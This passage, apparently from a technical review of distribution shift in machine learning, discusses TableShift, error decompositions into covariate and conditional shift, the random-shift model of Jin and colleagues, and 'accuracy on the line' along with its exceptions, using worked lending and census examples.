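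*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collects 15 binary prediction tasks from finance, education, public policy and medicine. In every task, the deployment data come from a group left out of training, such as another region or type of insurance. The paper compares 19 methods, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and several techniques meant to make models robust to shift. The table shows eight of the tasks, with the loss for a well-tuned tree model in the last column.

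| Task | What differs in deployment | Change in label frequency (points) | Measured covariate shift | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' next answers | School | 26 | 24,055 | 34.5 |
| Home-equity loans | Lower outside credit rating | 31 | 19 | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 41 | 5.8 | 14.5 |
| College completion | Type of college | 18 | 43,566 | 11.2 |
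| Deaths in intensive care | Insurance type | 4 | 64 billion | 6.3 |
| Lead in children's blood | Poverty level | 5 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | Race | 18 | 12 | 4.5 |
| Income | Region | 8 | 31 | 1.3 |

Across tasks and methods, the size of the gap correlated at about 0.7 with the squared change in label frequency (the reported values are 0.70, 0.71 and 0.73). It had no clear relation to the measures of covariate and conditional shift.

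The correlation with label frequency depends heavily on the four tasks with the largest losses. For the tuned tree models, it is 0.64 across all 15 tasks but only 0.14 without those four. Diabetes and college completion have almost the same change in label frequency, yet the loss on one is more than twice the loss on the other.

Part of the relation is also arithmetic. If a model gives everyone the label that was most common in training, its accuracy equals that label's frequency, and any fall in the frequency lowers accuracy by the same amount. This seems to have happened on several tasks. On home-equity loans, eight of the twelve methods tested had the same accuracy, 74.5% on reference data and 43.1% on deployment data, and the loss of 31.4 points matches the change in label frequency. On lead in children's blood, all twelve methods scored 97.1% and 92.0%, and the loss of 5.1 points also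 matches the change in label frequency.

Gardner and colleagues also report that in-distribution accuracy and label change together explain about 99% of the variance in shifted accuracy (given as both 0.993 and 0.996). In-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.81 with shifted accuracy. Their published scores don't support such a close fit. For CatBoost, one of the better tree methods, an ordinary linear regression over every task except voting explains about 72%. A regression without an intercept gives 99% on the same numbers if variation is measured from zero instead of from the mean, which is probably how the figure arose. Measured that way, predicting 77% accuracy for every task would explain 97% of the variation.

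A lender without outcome data could not use label change as a predictor because it cannot observe the change, but it might see the cause. The home-equity task trains on applicants whom an outside agency rated as safer and tests on those it rated as riskier, so the default rate changes along with an input. A distance measure would show that the ratings had shifted, but the lender would also need to know that the shift was towards more defaults.

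The lack of a relation between the gap and covariate shift is weaker evidence against distances as predictors of error than it looks. The measured distances range from 1.3 to 64 billion, probably because the columns had very different scales, so two intensive-care tasks dominate any linear correlation. The rank correlation between distance and loss, which avoids this problem, is 0.19 for the tuned tree models. With 15 tasks, that is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relation to a fairly strong positive one. The measure was also designed to compare labelled datasets, so it is not quite a shift distance in the sense used here.

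A more basic problem is that the measure of conditional shift cannot detect a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. It is a Fréchet distance between a neural network's internal activations on the two datasets, so it has the same limitation as any distance on inputs. Gardner and colleagues call their measures approximations and the analysis exploratory.

The choice of tasks also limits the evidence. The benchmark includes only tasks with a statistically significant gap. Where several ways of dividing the data seemed reasonable, the researchers tried them and kept the one with the largest gap. The benchmark therefore contains no benign shifts and cannot be used to estimate how often a large distance would have raised a false alarm.

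### Separating the two sources of a loss

A better way to measure the role of conditional shift is to compare errors on similar people before and after the shift. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a decomposition that does this. The difficulty is that nobody can compare the old and new error rates for an input that occurs in only one of the datasets. They therefore make the comparison on a shared distribution $S$, which gives most weight to inputs common in both:

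$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

With $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $e_{\text{dep}}(x)$ as the model's error rates at input $x$ before and after the shift, the error gap is the sum of three steps:

$$\Delta(f)=\big(\mathbb{E}_S e_{\text{ref}}-\mathbb{E}_P e_{\text{ref}}\big)+\mathbb{E}_S\big[e_{\text{dep}}-e_{\text{ref}}\big]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q e_{\text{dep}}-\mathbb{E}_S e_{\text{dep}}\big)$$

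The first step changes the mix of inputs from the reference data to the shared distribution and keeps the old error rates. The second keeps the mix fixed and switches to the new error rates, so it measures the harm from conditional shift. The third changes the mix to that of the deployment data and includes any harm from inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Suppose that, as the lender's applicants shift from people with long credit histories (A) to people with none (C), the error rate in A also rises from 2% to 10%.

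| Mix of applicants | Error rates within groups | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Old | 4.9% |
| Shared | Old | 6.5% |
| Shared | New | 11.0% |
| Deployment | New | 14.7% |

Conditional shift accounts for 4.5 of the 9.8 points lost, or 46%. The exact share depends partly on the mix chosen to measure the change in error rates. It would be 41% on the deployment mix and 49% on the reference mix. Cai and colleagues report that their conclusions are not very sensitive to the choice of shared distribution, but a share close to one half does not show which source dominates.

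To estimate the two middle rows, an engineer trains a classifier to separate reference inputs from deployment inputs, as for the proxy A-distance. The engineer then weights each reference point based on the classifier's probability that it came from the deployment data, and does the reverse for deployment points. Points that the classifier cannot confidently assign to either dataset get the most weight. The method needs labels for some of the deployment data, so an engineer can use it to explain a loss but not to detect one before outcomes arrive.

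Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose cause they knew. They trained a model to predict employment using only people aged 25 or under, then applied it to the general population. The method correctly attributed the drop in accuracy to a change in the inputs, mainly to people of kinds rarely or never seen in training. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented younger ones, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

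### Where large losses come from

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this decomposition to natural shifts in census, taxi and traffic-accident data, mostly between American states. It examines 169 pairs of training and deployment populations for which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Conditional shift caused more than half of the loss in 87.2% of these pairs, and more than 60% of the loss in 70.2%. The paper's introduction gives a rounder figure of 80% for the share of losses due mainly to conditional shift.

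The next table shows their main examples, with boosted trees as the model. The last column gives the remaining part of the loss, which is attributed to covariate shift.

| Shift | Total loss (points) | Share from conditional shift | Loss from covariate shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 1.1 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 3.5 |
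| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 6.3 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 8.6 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 5.6 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 11.2 |

The researchers created the last shift by changing the age mix within one state, because natural shifts mainly in the inputs were hard to find. The only natural one they describe is the change from 2010 to 2017.

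When the taxi model moved from New York to Bogotá, its accuracy fell by 16 points, but even perfect importance weighting would have predicted no loss. A distance on the inputs could still have been large, which would have been a correct warning, but only because the two cities differ in many ways, including some that affected the inputs.

Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with a large loss, so their percentages describe what causes harmful shifts, not how common they are. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied 7,650 pairs of states from three census datasets, with no minimum loss, and again concluded that conditional shift is the more common problem in tables. They also found that, for predicting public insurance coverage, fine-tuning a small neural network on 32 labelled people from the new state improved performance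 by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the worst shift.

### Missing variables

Conditional shift is common in tables mainly because they leave out things that affect the label. Let $U$ be such a missing variable. The relation that the model can learn is an average over it:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_u P(Y\mid X,u)\,P(u\mid X)$$

If $U$ becomes more common among people with the same recorded inputs, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, even if every person's outcome depends on $X$ and $U$ exactly as before.

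Suppose that two states have identical recorded inputs, and that in both, 80% of graduates and 40% of other people have a job. Graduates make up 20% of the first state and 60% of the second, so 48% of people have a job in the first and 64% in the second. A model trained in the first state predicts the more likely outcome for each person.

| Is education recorded? | Total variation distance between states | Error in first state | Error in second state |
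|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 48% | 64% |
| Yes | 0.40 | 36% | 28% |

When the table omits education, the model predicts that nobody has a job, and its error rises by 16 points while the distance stays at zero. When education is included, the distance is large and the error falls by 8 points. Recording education turns a harmful conditional shift that no distance can detect into a benign covariate shift that would probably set off an alarm. A distance computed on a table with more variables is therefore not comparable with one computed on a table with fewer, even for the same two populations.

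Cai and colleagues showed the harmful case of this pattern with real data. They trained a model on West Virginia data to predict employment without using education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Using their method, they attributed much of the loss to conditional shift. After they added education and retrained on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

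For the move from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues added a variable about English-language ability. The drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, while accuracy in California barely changed (81.7% to 81.8%). A validation set from California would therefore have given almost no reason to collect the variable. They also searched for the people whose inputs related to income most differently in the two places. For the tree model, these included college-educated women over 30 who worked full time in fields such as management, finance and law.

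Photographs usually contain most of what determines their labels. If annotators decide whether an image contains a dog by looking at it, the photographer's income or location can affect the label only through the pixels. A change of location may bring new breeds and backgrounds, but a given image should keep its label. This doesn't hold when labels are very noisy, as Liu and colleagues note, or when annotators follow different rules. It also doesn't hold for some image tasks, such as predicting from a scan whether a patient will later develop a disease, because the outcome depends on much that the scan doesn't show.

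A neural network can also create conditional shift by discarding information. Cai and colleagues studied satellite images of land use, with training images from before 2013 and deployment images from 2016 onwards. They compared ordinary training with a method that makes the embeddings of old and new images hard to tell apart. This method reduced the loss due to changes in the embeddings, but the relation between embeddings and labels changed more than under ordinary training, and overall accuracy on the new images was no better. As in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, anyone relying on a small distance between the embeddings would have been wrongly reassured about the model's accuracy.

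The way researchers define a label can create a conditional shift that is hard to tell from a real one. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) predicted a gene-activity score from measurements of human cells. A linear model's predictions had a rank correlation with the score of 0.44 in the original setting, 0.40 when the model was trained on another cell line, and 0.01 when it was trained on measurements from day 2 and tested on day 7. The researchers attribute the drop to a changed relation between measurements and labels. But they defined the score as the day 7 response minus the day 2 response, so high day 2 measurements tend to lower the score and high day 7 measurements tend to raise it. This definition may explain much of the change.

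### When the visible shift indicates the size of the hidden one

Even if conditional shift causes most large losses, an input distance can still be useful if populations with very different inputs also tend to differ greatly in how outcomes depend on inputs. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for this link. It analyses two large projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The data cover 25 hypotheses and 65 sites, with 680 studies that each tested one hypothesis at one site.

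The outcome in these studies is an effect estimate, such as the average difference between people who received a treatment and people who did not, rather than a classifier's error. But the statistical problem is similar. A researcher knows the effect at one site, has only background information about the participants at another, and wants to know how much the effect there might differ.

The usual approach is importance weighting, in this case using age, sex and other recorded characteristics. If covariate shift fully explained the difference between sites, the reweighted effect would match the effect at the second site apart from sampling error. Jin and colleagues found that it often did not match, and that a substantial conditional shift remained after they adjusted for the covariates, as in the census data.

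Yet the size of the covariate shift usually bounded the size of the conditional shift. This pattern appeared only after the researchers put both shifts on a standardised scale. In simplified form, let $Z$ be a number for each participant whose average is the effect, and let $g(x)$ be the average of $Z$ at the first site among people with characteristics $x$. The part of $Z$ that the characteristics predict is $g(X)$, and the rest is $Z-g(X)$. Each shift is then divided by the standard deviation of its own part at the first site:

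$$t_X=\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[g(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[g(X)]}{\sigma_P\big(g(X)\big)},\qquad t_{Y\mid X}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[Z-g(X)]}{\sigma_P\big(Z-g(X)\big)}$$

The second numerator needs no subtraction because the average of $Z-g(X)$ at the first site is zero.

Suppose $Z$ has a standard deviation of 1 and the recorded characteristics explain 10% of its variance. The standard deviation is then 0.32 for the predictable part and 0.95 for the rest. If both standardised shifts are 0.1, the raw covariate shift is 0.032 and the raw conditional shift is 0.095, three times as large. Anyone comparing the raw numbers would conclude that the covariate shift greatly understates the conditional shift.

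### The random-shift model

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which nature changes a population at random. Imagine dividing the first site's population into $M$ small groups of equal size, each containing people with nearly the same characteristics and outcomes. To create the second population, nature multiplies the share of each group by an independent random weight $W$ and rescales the shares to add up to 1. For any quantity $h$ computed from a person's data, the change in its average is then approximately

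$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]-\mathbb{E}_P[h]\;\sim\;N\big(0,\;\delta^2\,\sigma_P^2(h)\big),\qquad \delta^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{M\,(\mathbb{E}W)^2}$$

The change in any quantity's average, divided by that quantity's standard deviation, therefore has the same typical size $\delta$, whether the quantity is age, the predictable part of the outcome or the unpredictable part. A researcher can estimate $\delta$ from the recorded characteristics and use it to judge how large the conditional shift might be.

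One characteristic is not enough to estimate $\delta$ well, since its average may happen to stay the same. With ten unrelated characteristics, the estimate is typically off by about a fifth, before counting sampling error.

The model also explains why reweighting helps little. In the example with 10% explained variance and $\delta=0.1$, the effects at two sites typically differ by 0.1. A perfect adjustment for covariates removes only the predictable part and leaves a typical difference of 0.095. Covariate shift is therefore more useful for judging how uncertain the estimate should be than for correcting it, which it barely does. Jin and colleagues use it to construct prediction intervals for the effect at a site where they observe only the covariates, and they report that these intervals are reliable and efficient.

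The relation is between the sizes of the shifts, not their directions. The two parts of $Z$ are uncorrelated at the first site, so under the model their shifts are approximately independent. If the second site's participants are older in a way that should raise the effect by 0.03, the conditional shift is still equally likely to raise or lower it.

Jin and colleagues limit their claim to natural variation that no adversary has chosen. This limit matters because the model requires a shift that affects recorded and unrecorded features alike. When the labels of the lender's group A reverse, only the outcomes change, so the $\delta$ estimated from the covariates is zero. A failed join in a data pipeline is not adversarial, but it also violates the model, because it changes the meaning of one column and leaves the people unchanged. The experiments also favoured the model because every laboratory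 followed the same protocol, whereas a lender may change its definition of default.

### From effect estimates to classification error

The error rate of the lender's classifier is also an average, so the random-shift model applies to it. The quantity averaged is $h$, which is 1 when the classifier is wrong about a person and 0 otherwise. If the reference error is 4.9%, the standard deviation of $h$ is 0.216. With $\delta=0.1$, the error gap is typically 2.2 percentage points in size and lies between about −4.2 and +4.2 points in 95% of shifts. At $\delta=0.2$ the range is twice as wide. A larger distance would make a large increase in error more likely, although half of all shifts would still lower the error.

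The covariance formula for the error gap also gives this result if the weights are random. The correlation $\rho$ between the weights and the model's errors is then positive as often as negative, and its typical size does not depend on the shift.

Jin and colleagues did not test this extension, and there are reasons to expect it to work less well. A model is fitted to the reference population, so it has an advantage there that it may lose elsewhere. In the language studies, average scores fell on all seven tasks, whereas the calculation above predicts as many gains as losses. Companies also often change a population deliberately. If the lender starts to advertise to people with no credit history, it increases the share of the group on which its model does worst.

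The census results neither confirm nor contradict the extension. Conditional shift can cause most of a loss in raw points, as Liu and colleagues found, and still have the same standardised size as the covariate shift. TableShift's distances were not standardised, and all its tasks have a gap by design. The 7,650 pairs of states that Zeng and colleagues collected would be a much better test, because they include small losses as well as large ones. A researcher could estimate $\delta$ from each pair's inputs and check whether the error gaps spread out as $\delta$ grows. For now, the evidence for the link comes from one team's analysis of psychology experiments.

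## Many models on one shift: accuracy on the line and its exceptions

The language and census studies compared many shifts, while the opposite design keeps one shift fixed and varies the model. A researcher runs many models on a labelled reference dataset and a labelled shifted one, then plots each model as a point, with accuracy on the reference data (in-distribution accuracy) on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted data (out-of-distribution accuracy) on the vertical axis. A distance computed on the raw inputs is the same for every model in the plot, as it was for Baweja's thirteen detectors.

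### Rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models from about a decade of research on new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The researchers built these sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original, and two of them labelled the images using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid crowd workers to pick out the images that showed each class. The table gives a few of the results.

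| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

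Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error is only about 1 point, so chance cannot explain the losses. Another suspect was overfitting, since researchers had tuned their models on the old test sets for years. In that case, the newest models should have gained little on the new images. Instead, the points fell close to two straight lines (in percent):

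$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.69\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}-72.7\qquad \text{ImageNet: } \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}-20.2$$

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to a gain of 1.69 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are slightly harder, although they cannot rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

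On CIFAR-10, the largest accuracy drop in the table is more than four times the smallest, for the same shift. The best network lost the fewest points, but its error nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's error less than doubled. Which model was more robust therefore depends on whether the increase in error is measured in absolute or relative terms.

The researchers also made three versions of the new ImageNet test set from one pool of photographs. The versions differ in selection frequency, which is the share of crowd workers who picked an image as an example of its class. Selection frequency averaged 0.71 in the original test set.

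| Version | Average selection frequency | Difference from original | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original | 0.73 | 0.02 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.14 | −3.2 |
| Most frequently selected images | 0.93 | 0.22 | +2.1 |

Using the difference in selection frequency as a shift distance would rank the three versions in exactly the wrong order. Images that nearly all workers pick tend to be easy, so the two larger differences are shifts towards easier images. The first version is harder for some reason that selection frequency does not capture and that Recht and colleagues could not identify. In a small test on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old.

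### Testing the pattern on more than 3,000 models

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues checked how far the pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks, on five reference datasets and tested them on a range of shifts. The paper's title is now the usual name for the pattern.

They plotted accuracies on the probit scale, $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3. The scale stretches the region near 100%, and the points then fit a straight line more closely. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

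| Reference data | Shifted data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Two rebuilt test sets | 1,060 | 0.995 and 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes from other collections (CINIC-10, STL-10) | 949 and 456 | 0.991 and 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
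| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, changing a model's size, stopping its training early or giving it less data moved it along the line but not off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved models off the line. On the wildlife camera photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on the wildlife photographs. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10 also had their own line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets.

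Some shifts had no clear line. One is Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in images of small tissue patches from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals used in training, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. These models have the same reference error and the same input distance, but their error gaps range from 0 to 45 points. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Part of the cause may be that patches from the same slide look alike, so a large test set contains far fewer independent cases than images.

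For CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, $R^2$ was only 0.44.

### Slopes and intercepts that no distance supplies

Where the line holds, a team choosing a model for one shift can pick the one with the highest in-distribution accuracy. The line also gives much tighter predictions than theoretical distance bounds. Some models lost 15 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, so a bound that covers every model must allow a loss of at least that much. For ResNet-110, such a bound permits any accuracy from 78.5% to 100%. The fitted line predicts 85.3%, and the true accuracy was 85.2%.

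But fitting the line required labels for the new images. Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that accuracy on the line does not help estimate a model's accuracy under the shift without such labels. Each shift has its own slope and intercept, and these can differ considerably even between shifts of equal size.

Suppose that 60% of a lender's applicants have long credit histories (A), 20% have short ones (B) and 20% have none (C). In one shift, a fifth of all applicants move from A to B, and in another, a fifth move from A to C. B and C are equally common initially, so both shifts have a total variation distance of 0.20 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.039 bits. The lender's three models have error rates of 5%, 4% and 3% in both A and B, and 40%, 30% and 20% in C.

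| Model | Reference accuracy | After the shift from A to B | After the shift from A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 88.0% | 88.0% | 81.0% |
| Middle | 90.8% | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| Best | 93.6% | 93.6% | 90.2% |

Under both shifts, the three models' accuracies fall exactly on a line. The line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 for the first shift, and a slope of 1.64 and an intercept of −63.6 for the second. With a tolerance of 2 points, the first shift is benign for all three models and the second is harmful for all three. The models rank the same throughout, so the lender would choose well under either shift, but it could not tell from the ranking or the distance whether the chosen model still works. Importance weighting would recover both lines here.

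### Why models might fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple mechanism as an illustration. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Each model has a skill $k$ and classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(k-\tau)$. Its accuracy on the whole test set is then

$$\mathrm{acc}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{k-m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right)$$

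On the probit scale, accuracy is a linear function of skill on every test set, so the models' accuracies on any two test sets lie on a line. If $s=1$ and the average difficulty rises by 0.5, a model with 90% accuracy falls to 82% and one with 60% falls to 46%. The weaker model loses more points, as happened on CIFAR-10.

Miller and colleagues derive a line from the geometry of the data instead. In their model, two equally common classes lie around opposite centres, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift multiplies the centre by $\alpha$, adds a step of length $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies the spread by $\gamma$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$,

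$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{dep}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ref}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the random direction. With $d$ features, this cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, so in high dimensions the second term is nearly zero and every classifier falls close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

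The same formula separates the part of a shift that affects accuracy from the part that mostly adds distance. With 10,000 features and centres $2\sigma$ from the origin, the best linear classifier is right 97.7% of the time. After a random step of $5\sigma$, an ideal classifier could tell old points from new ones about 99% of the time, yet the linear classifier's accuracy typically changes by only 0.3 points. If the centres instead move $0.6\sigma$ towards the origin ($\alpha=0.7$), its accuracy falls to 91.9%.

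The derivation assumes that $\Delta$ points in a random direction. An adversary who knows the models can choose $\Delta$ to hurt particular ones, and pretraining data may contain information about $\Delta$ that lifts some models above the line. The derivation also assumes that the shift preserves the shape of the data's spread. If the reference data vary a lot in some directions and little in others, adding equal noise in all directions does the most harm to classifiers that rely on the directions with little variation, so two models with the same reference accuracy can have very different accuracy on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found that replacing equal noise with noise that had the same covariance as the images raised $R^2$ from 0.44 to 0.93. This supports the explanation for this case, although the distribution of photographs is very different from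 the two round clusters in the theory.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) explains these trends by the similarity of the models' mistakes, without assuming a particular data distribution. For example, three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% make similar mistakes if each stronger model is right on every example that a weaker one gets right.

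| Which models are right | Reference share | Share after shift |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 60% | 45% |
| Only the middle and best | 10% | 12% |
| Only the best | 10% | 12% |
| None | 20% | 31% |

The accuracies after the shift are 45%, 57% and 69%. They lie on a line with slope 1.2 because the two groups of images that separate the models grew by the same factor. If the first group had instead changed to 50% of the images, and the two that separate the models to 40% and 0%, the accuracies would have been 50%, 90% and 90%, far from any line.

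Mania and Sra prove that the points stay close to a line if stronger models rarely fail where weaker ones succeed, and if the shift changes the frequency of each group of inputs that separates the models by a roughly similar factor. Their argument requires both conditions. If three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% made their mistakes independently, a shift no larger by their measure than the one between the two ImageNet test sets could change those accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%.

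Their condition doesn't limit the share of images that all the models get right or all get wrong. In the table, the share that all get right fell by 15 points, which is the weakest model's entire loss. The other two models lost only 13 and 11 points because the share of images that some but not all models get right grew. A shift can therefore preserve the line while lowering accuracy by any amount, and its total variation distance can also be large.

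Mania and Sra compared pairs of 66 ImageNet models and found that the chance that the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong was below 9% for every pair, and below 5% for 76% of pairs. They do not know why the models are so similar. They mention one exception to the line on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, a network called CLIP that was trained on 400 million captioned images from many sources. CLIP was more accurate than the line predicted, and they guess that its mistakes differ from those of earlier models.

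### Models that gain on the reference data and lose on the new

In some cases, a model with higher in-distribution accuracy does worse after a shift. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a classifier trained on images of cows in pasture and camels in desert, which may learn to label any animal on green grass a cow. The background is then a spurious feature, which helps the model on the reference data but misleads it elsewhere.

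Suppose the animal's shape gives the right answer for 85% of images everywhere, while the background gives it for 95% of reference images and 40% of new ones. A model that always uses the shape scores 85% on both. One that uses the background for half the images, chosen at random, scores 90% and 62.5%, and one that always uses the background scores 95% and 40%. These models also lie exactly on a line, but its slope is −4.5, so the model with the best validation score is the worst one for the new data.

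In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten further seeds for one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse at the new hospital. In-distribution accuracy varied little among these versions, so the researchers also trained about 24,000 versions with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Over this wider range, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

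An earlier large study had found no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues reproduced its result by plotting only the models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together. The points then formed a vertical band, because the differences between networks hid the trend within each one. The choice of models can therefore hide an inverse pattern. The same objection applies to the models that showed the pattern, since few teams would deploy a model trained with a diversity penalty. But the weaker version of the pattern also appeared under ordinary training, and the researchers found inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of five further datasets without using the penalty.

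Spurious features do not always reverse the line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the deciding factor can be whether the model has memorised wrong labels in its training data. A feature that determines the true label cannot help the model memorise an example with a wrong one, so the model has to use irrelevant features of that example. If a shift later changes those features in an unfavourable direction, the model misclassifies inputs it used to get right.

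Their first test used Colored MNIST, where the task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and the digit's colour is correlated with the label. They trained networks to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, then tested them on data where colour and label were less strongly correlated. When few training labels were wrong, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher accuracy on the shifted data, but when many were wrong, they had lower accuracy on it.

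The second test used satellite images of 30 kinds of object, in a dataset with an artificial correlation between region and label. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks and compared three conditions.

| Training labels | Does the network fit all of them? | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Positive |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | Yes | Negative |
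| Noise added with probability 0.5 | No, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller network | Positive but weaker |

The comparison is good evidence that memorising the wrong labels caused the reversal. In an appendix, the researchers report evidence that the reversal also required the spurious correlation. Their theorem for linear classifiers gives a lower bound on the error after a shift, and this bound grows with the number and size of the weights on irrelevant features. The theorem applies when the shift pushes those features against the model's predictions and many inputs lie near the decision boundary.

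The simulations used 300 features, only one of them relevant, and 20% wrong labels. Training on more data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy on the shifted data, because the larger dataset contained more wrong labels to memorise. Few real datasets have as many wrong labels as the satellite experiment, so these results establish a mechanism but don't show how common it is.

### Subsets that reverse the line

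A positive correlation across a whole dataset can also hide a negative one in a large part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 710 to 4,200 models per benchmark. They then searched each shifted dataset for the examples on which the two accuracies were most negatively correlated, using some of the models to choose the examples and others to check the correlation. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

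| Shifted data | Examples | Size of subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from another photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife at another camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
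| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the whole set and −0.60 for the subset. Random subsets still showed a strong positive correlation, so small sample size alone does not explain the reversal. The subsets also had recognisable content. Models that were better overall did worse on X-rays of patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The wildlife subset contained more partly hidden animals and infrared photographs.

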